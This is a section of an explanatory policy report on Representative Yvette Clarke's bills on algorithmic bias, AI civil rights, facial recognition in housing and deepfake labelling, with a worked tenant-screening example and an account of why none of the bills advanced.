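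Her underlying argument was reasonable, since a country needs much the same laboratories, vaccines and public health staff whether a dangerous virus is natural or designed with AI. But her prepared statement proposed nothing specific to AI. A witness at the hearing, Dr. Pannu, did offer a concrete option, saying that Congress could require all companies that make custom DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025).

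### Chairing the Congressional Black Caucus

Clarke's highest-profile post is outside the committee, as chair of the Congressional Black Caucus since January 2025. She speaks for nearly all the Black Democrats in Congress and has a national audience for the argument that biased software and expensive internet service are civil rights problems, but the post gives her no authority over hearings or bills. Caucus members have traditionally gained that authority by staying in Congress long enough to lead committees (Contreras, 2026, *Jeffries nears historic speakership as power shifts in Congress*).

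Clarke's committee work has been only loosely linked to her leadership of the Congressional Black Caucus. Only eight of the 43 colleagues who signed her December 2025 letter on state AI laws belonged to the caucus, so the letter was not a caucus campaign. The caucus also had more immediate concerns. *Clarke Leads CBC Under Intense Political Tensions* (Fields, 2026) described her leadership mainly in terms of defending civil rights against the Trump administration. In April 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act's limits on district maps, which put more Black members' seats at risk.

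The November elections eased that pressure for now. Thirteen new Black Democrats will enter Congress in January 2027, the largest such class since 1993, according to Michelle (2026), in *Congress To Welcome Largest Class Of New Black Democrats*. Clarke may no longer chair the caucus when they arrive. Each of the four chairs before her served two years, and her term would end in January if she does the same. By early December the caucus had not publicly named its next chair.

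### The new majority

Democrats will control the committee from January 2027, and Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, reported that they were already preparing to take over. Clarke is the senior Democrat on the Oversight and Investigations subcommittee, which makes her a natural candidate to chair it. But committee Democrats choose their subcommittee chairs, giving seniority heavy weight, and they had not publicly named any by early December.

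As chair, she could hold the hearings on Kennedy's department that Republicans refused, or summon chatbot companies to discuss their safety data. The law firm K&L Gates expects investigations to increase under Democratic control (*Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*, 2026).

The commerce subcommittee matters more for her bills. Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, who led its Democrats in 2025, is retiring, so someone else will decide whether proposals on privacy and algorithms get a hearing there. Clarke could seek that chair instead, which would give her a direct say over legislation but not the wider reach of investigations. President Trump could still veto her bills whichever post she held.

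## How did civil rights and election concerns shape her bills on algorithms and deepfakes?

Between April and July 2019, Clarke introduced three bills on biased algorithms, deepfakes, and facial recognition in public housing, and she has kept returning to them since. She argued for the algorithm and housing bills mainly on civil rights grounds, and for the deepfake bill mainly as a way to protect elections.

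### The bills of 2019

Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act first, on April 10, and Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Cory Booker of New Jersey sponsored the companion bill. It would have applied to companies that made more than $50 million a year or held data on more than 1 million people. Those companies would have had to check their automated decision systems for bias, errors and privacy risks under rules from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and fix any problems they found.

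In *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019), published by Ron Wyden's office, Clarke justified the bill by saying that "algorithms shouldn't have an exemption from our anti-discrimination laws". Those laws already applied to algorithms, and the federal housing department had just used the Fair Housing Act to charge Facebook with letting advertisers discriminate by race, religion and disability. The harder problem was finding the discrimination. Booker recalled that Black couples like his parents were steered away from certain New Jersey neighbourhoods in 1969, and said the same treatment was harder to detect when software decided which homes people saw. People who never see an advertisement don't know to complain about it, so the bill required companies to look for the bias themselves.

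Clarke introduced the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act on June 12, 2019. It would have required people who made deepfakes to label them. A doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had recently drawn more than 2.5 million views on Facebook, and Clarke said she wanted to prevent foreign and domestic interference in elections, according to Brooklyn Eagle (2019). However, the opening statement at a House Intelligence Committee (2019) hearing the next day described the Pelosi video as a crude fake made without AI.

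The housing bill grew out of a dispute in Clarke's district. City & State New York (2019) reported that the managers of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilised complex in Brownsville, wanted to install facial recognition, and tenants took legal action to stop them. Clarke's office said the tenants' protest had "acted as a catalyst" for the bill. On July 25, Clarke, Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan announced the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act, which would ban facial recognition and similar technology in most federally funded housing. In a statement that Courthouse News published, Clarke objected that the technology was much less accurate for women and people of color. She also wanted safeguards for how landlords stored and shared the data.

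The bill would probably not have helped the tenants who inspired it, because it covered only homes with federal assistance and they lived in a rent-stabilised building, a private building where the state limits rents. Their landlord dropped the plan that November anyway. Clarke reintroduced the bill in 2021 and again in April 2025, when she called facial recognition "too inaccurate and too defective" for Americans to trust, according to the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke. The current version would also require the housing department to report to Congress on how the technology affects tenants, according to the housing advocacy group NLIHC's *Representatives Clarke (D-NY), Pressley (D-MA), and Tlaib Introduce Bill* (2025).

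### The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025

The algorithm bill has changed more than the housing bill. In 2022 the sponsors added a public repository of information about companies' algorithms and a Bureau of Technology inside the FTC (Hendrix 2022, *Lawmakers Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act*). In 2023 they stressed that the bill also applied to generative AI, which produces text and images, when companies used it for important decisions.

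Clarke introduced the latest version, H.R. 5511, on September 19, 2025, for much the same reasons as in 2019. She said that Americans had the same civil liberties online as anywhere else, and that companies were handing final decisions to systems "too often plagued by bias" (Yvette Clarke's office, 2025).

The bill applies to companies with average annual receipts above $50 million, equity above $250 million, or data on more than a million people, households or devices. It also covers smaller suppliers that build algorithms for those companies, if they have more than $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity. These dollar amounts would rise with inflation, according to *H.R. 5511*, a summary from the advocacy platform LegisLetter.

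The bill covers decisions that significantly affect someone's access to education, work, housing, health care, financial services, utilities, family planning or legal services, or what they pay for them. The FTC could add others. But the bill applies only to organisations that the FTC already regulates, which leaves out banks and most non-profits. A bank or private university could use a biased system for lending or admissions without having to assess it. The bill also does not cover police departments or election offices.

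The House and Senate versions differ over what counts as an algorithm. Clarke's House bill covers machine learning, AI and similar techniques, according to Congress Docket's *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*. The U.S. Senate's companion bill, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), covers any computation used as a basis for a decision. A simple points system that deducts 20 points for a missed payment would fall under the Senate bill but perhaps not under the House bill.

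### How it would work for a tenant-screening company

Suppose a company with $20 million in annual revenue plans to sell landlords a score that predicts whether an applicant will pay the rent. It builds the score with machine learning, using credit histories and court eviction records. Although the company's revenue is below $50 million, the bill applies because the company holds data on 3 million people and renting a home is one of the listed decisions.

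The company must do an impact assessment before it launches the score. The Senate text details the steps, and the House bill follows the same outline. The company first describes how landlords previously chose tenants and what was wrong with that method. It consults those the score could affect, such as tenants' groups, and records which of their recommendations it rejected and why. Then it tests how well the score predicts missed rent and whether it works worse for some groups, including groups defined by race, sex, age and disability. If the company doesn't know applicants' race, it can estimate it from information such as ZIP codes. It must also document the source and quality of its court records, and check whether applicants get notice of the score and a way to challenge it.

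If the tests show that the score underrates Black applicants because it counts eviction cases that judges dismissed, the company must try to remove or reduce the effect, perhaps by leaving those cases out. If it leaves the problem in place, it must record its reasons.

The company sends the FTC a summary report before the launch and every year after, with its test results, the harms it found and what it did about them. It keeps the full assessment in its own records for three years after it retires the score. The FTC then publishes a smaller set of facts in a searchable public repository, including the company's name, the decision involved, its data sources and a link to any appeal process. The Senate text doesn't require the FTC to publish the results of the bias tests there. A rejected applicant could learn that the company used eviction records but might never learn that its score worked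 worse for people like her.

If the company skipped the assessment, the FTC could treat that as an unfair or deceptive business practice and seek penalties. A state attorney general could also sue on behalf of residents. The bill gives the applicant no right to sue, opt out of the score, or appeal it.

The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that. Even if the bill became law in 2027, the company might not have to comply until 2031.

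### Costs and the case for one national framework

Republicans on Energy and Commerce have often argued that AI rules burden small companies too much. Clarke's bill partly addresses that objection with thresholds that exempt a start-up with little revenue and data on few people. But a supplier with $6 million in revenue could have to test, consult and report much like a company a hundred times its size.

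The Senate text requires most steps only "to the extent possible" and lets companies explain what they could not do. It also lets them keep the full assessments private, which helps protect trade secrets. These concessions make the bill cheaper to follow but easier to evade, because a company that doesn't want to find bias could say it lacked the data to look for it. The bill has no official cost estimate because the Congressional Budget Office normally produces one only after a committee approves a bill.

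The rival proposal, which President Trump backed in his December 2025 order, would replace state AI laws with a single, light national framework. Clarke's bill leaves state and local laws in force, so a company selling nationwide would have to meet the new federal requirements as well as Colorado's. That is a weakness for anyone who wants simpler rules. Clarke would reply that a light federal standard could leave people with less protection than their states already give them.

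The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which Frank Pallone sponsored in 2022, would have overridden most state privacy laws and, in return, given people throughout the country new rights over their data. It adopted the central idea of Clarke's bill, requiring companies to assess algorithms that posed a serious risk of harm and send the results to the FTC. It also barred companies from using personal data to discriminate. The assessment requirement was narrower than Clarke's, covering only companies with at least $250 million in revenue and either data on millions of people or sensitive data on a smaller number. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53 to 2 that July, but the full House never voted on it.

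A successor bill in 2024 also originally included rules on algorithms and discrimination. Its sponsors removed them that June to win over Republican leaders, and civil rights groups withdrew their support. The committee then cancelled its vote.

### The AI Civil Rights Act

On December 2, 2025, less than three months after introducing H.R. 5511, Clarke introduced a much stronger bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356). The Senate received a matching bill the same day. H.R. 5511 would make companies look for discrimination and try to reduce it, while H.R. 6356 would ban it, as the text in AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) shows.

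| | H.R. 5511 | H.R. 6356 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Larger companies and some of their suppliers | Any size, including banks and non-profits |
| Discriminatory effects | Company must test for them and try to reduce them | Illegal unless the company can justify them |
| Who does the assessment | The company | An independent auditor, if harm is plausible |
| Elections | Not listed | Listed |
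| Who can sue | FTC and states | FTC, states and individuals |

The ban covers disparate impact, an unjustified difference in how a practice affects people of different races, sexes or other protected groups, even if no one intended it. If the tenant-screening score excluded more Black applicants, the company would have to prove it needed the score for a substantial and legitimate purpose, such as avoiding unpaid rent. It would still lose if another method could serve that purpose with less effect on Black applicants.

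A rejected applicant could sue, and if she won, the court could award her three times her losses or $15,000 per violation, whichever was greater. The company could not use a contract clause to force her into private arbitration. The FTC would also have to write rules on when people could ask for a human decision instead of an automated one, or appeal an automated decision to a person. Private lawsuits matter more when the government is reluctant to act, and in April 2025 President Trump had told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

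The bill also addresses both of Clarke's main concerns, civil rights and elections. Its list of important decisions includes redistricting, the location of polling places, and the removal of names from voter rolls. A county that used an algorithm to remove names from its rolls would probably not have to meet the main requirements, since the bill covers users engaged in commercial activity. But the company that built the software for the county would need to have it evaluated and could not sell it if it unjustifiably removed more voters of one race.

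The broader rules would be expensive. Because the bill sets no minimum business size, a small landlord who bought the tenant-screening score would have his own duties, including an annual check for harm. The objection about small companies is therefore much harder to answer for this bill than for H.R. 5511.

### Labels and lawsuits for deepfakes

Clarke reintroduced the deepfake bill in 2021 and again in September 2023, when Glenn Ivey of Maryland joined her. She described disinformation from domestic extremists and foreign actors as a threat to democracy and national security. The *DEEPFAKES Accountability Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023) requires anyone who makes a deepfake to label it if they intend to distribute it online or know that someone will.

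A video with sound would need a spoken warning, a written statement shown throughout at the bottom of the picture, and a link or icon. It would also need embedded technology that identifies it as altered or made by AI. An audio recording would have to begin with a spoken warning and, if it ran longer than two minutes, repeat it at regular intervals.

Breaking these rules could bring a civil penalty of up to $150,000 per recording. A knowing violation could bring up to five years in prison if it involved a sexual deepfake meant to humiliate or harass someone, fraud, foreign interference in an election, or an attempt to cause violence or disrupt an official proceeding, if the attempt posed a credible threat of doing so. The same penalties would apply to removing someone else's labels.

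Victims could sue for their actual losses or a fixed sum, whichever was greater. The fixed sum was $50,000 for a person who suffered harm or faced a real risk of it, $100,000 if the deepfake showed extreme or outrageous conduct, and $150,000 if it was sexual and meant to humiliate or harass. Victims could also ask to file their claims under seal so that a lawsuit did not draw more attention to the deepfake.

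But the bill lets people sue only if a label is missing or altered, so a woman who appeared in a fully labelled pornographic deepfake would have to rely on other laws. Congress has since addressed that harm more directly with the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI fakes, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

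### Disclosure in political advertisements

Clarke took a narrower approach to elections in the REAL Political Advertisements Act, introduced on May 2, 2023. A week earlier, on the day President Biden announced his re-election campaign, the Republican National Committee had released an advertisement with AI-generated scenes of a second Biden term, including a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The advertisement prompted Clarke's bill, which would have required political advertisements containing AI-generated images or video to carry a clear statement disclosing them. She warned that such material could deceive voters in the 2024 campaign. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota introduced a companion bill.

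The Republican advertisement already carried a small notice that its images came from AI, so the bill would have required what the party had largely done voluntarily. In January 2024, a robocall in New Hampshire used an AI imitation of Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the primary. Because the call had no images, the bill's disclosure rule probably would not have covered it.

Neither this bill nor the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act appears to have returned since the new Congress began in January 2025.

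### Free speech and dishonest makers

EFF, a digital rights organisation, objected to the 2019 deepfake bill because some makers could face criminal penalties without proof of harm. It also criticised the bill for leaving "humiliate" undefined and for exempting federal officials acting for public safety or national security.

The 2023 text exempts parody that a reasonable person would not mistake for reality. Makers could also ask the Attorney General whether they needed a label, or seek a waiver if the rules interfered with lawful speech. These provisions help, but they leave a satirist asking a political appointee for permission to publish. The text also keeps the exemption for officials, and its civil penalty requires no proof of harm or intent to harm. The bill faces considerable risk in court. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election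 deepfakes on free speech grounds. The REAL Political Advertisements Act is safer because it only requires disclosure in political advertising, where courts have long accepted rules on naming the sponsor.

A more practical objection is that people who make deepfakes to deceive will not label them. Armand Cucciniello, a former Defense Department strategist, doubted that the 2019 bill would deter amateurs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bill won’t stop meddling in 2020 elections, say technology experts*. Clarke said in ABC7 Chicago's *Bill would criminalize 'extremely harmful' online 'deepfakes'* that her bill would "establish a baseline so we can discern who is intending to harm us".

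Clarke's bill works best when investigators can identify who made the deepfake. Prosecutors and victims would then have a fairly simple case based on the missing label, and would not need to argue at length about how the deepfake affected its audience. The bill does little about anonymous accounts or about foreign intelligence services, the threat Clarke stressed most. It applies to offences committed abroad when the person shown is American, but a Russian operative is unlikely to appear in an American court.

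### What happened to the bills

None of these bills has become law or left a House committee, even though Democrats held the House from 2019 to 2022. Clarke was vice chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee for the first two of those years, but the committee did not vote on her Algorithmic Accountability Act then or after she reintroduced it in 2022. Its work on the privacy bill that year probably explains part of the delay, since that bill addressed some of the same issues and had Republican support.

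The deepfake bill went first to the Judiciary Committee, where Clarke had no seat. LegiScan's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* shows that the 2019 version never left the committee's crime subcommittee. The 2021 version also died while Democrats held the majority, as did the housing bill in both Congresses.

Clarke introduced the political advertising bill in a Republican-controlled House, and it expired at the end of 2024. In May 2024, a Senate committee approved a similar disclosure bill from Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, but the full Senate did not pass it.

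The algorithm, civil rights and housing bills of 2025 will expire in January 2027. If Clarke reintroduces the Algorithmic Accountability Act, it will need more support within her own party. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* lists 31 sponsors, including Clarke, all Democrats. In May 2026, LegisLetter counted only five cosponsors among the 54 members of Energy and Commerce.
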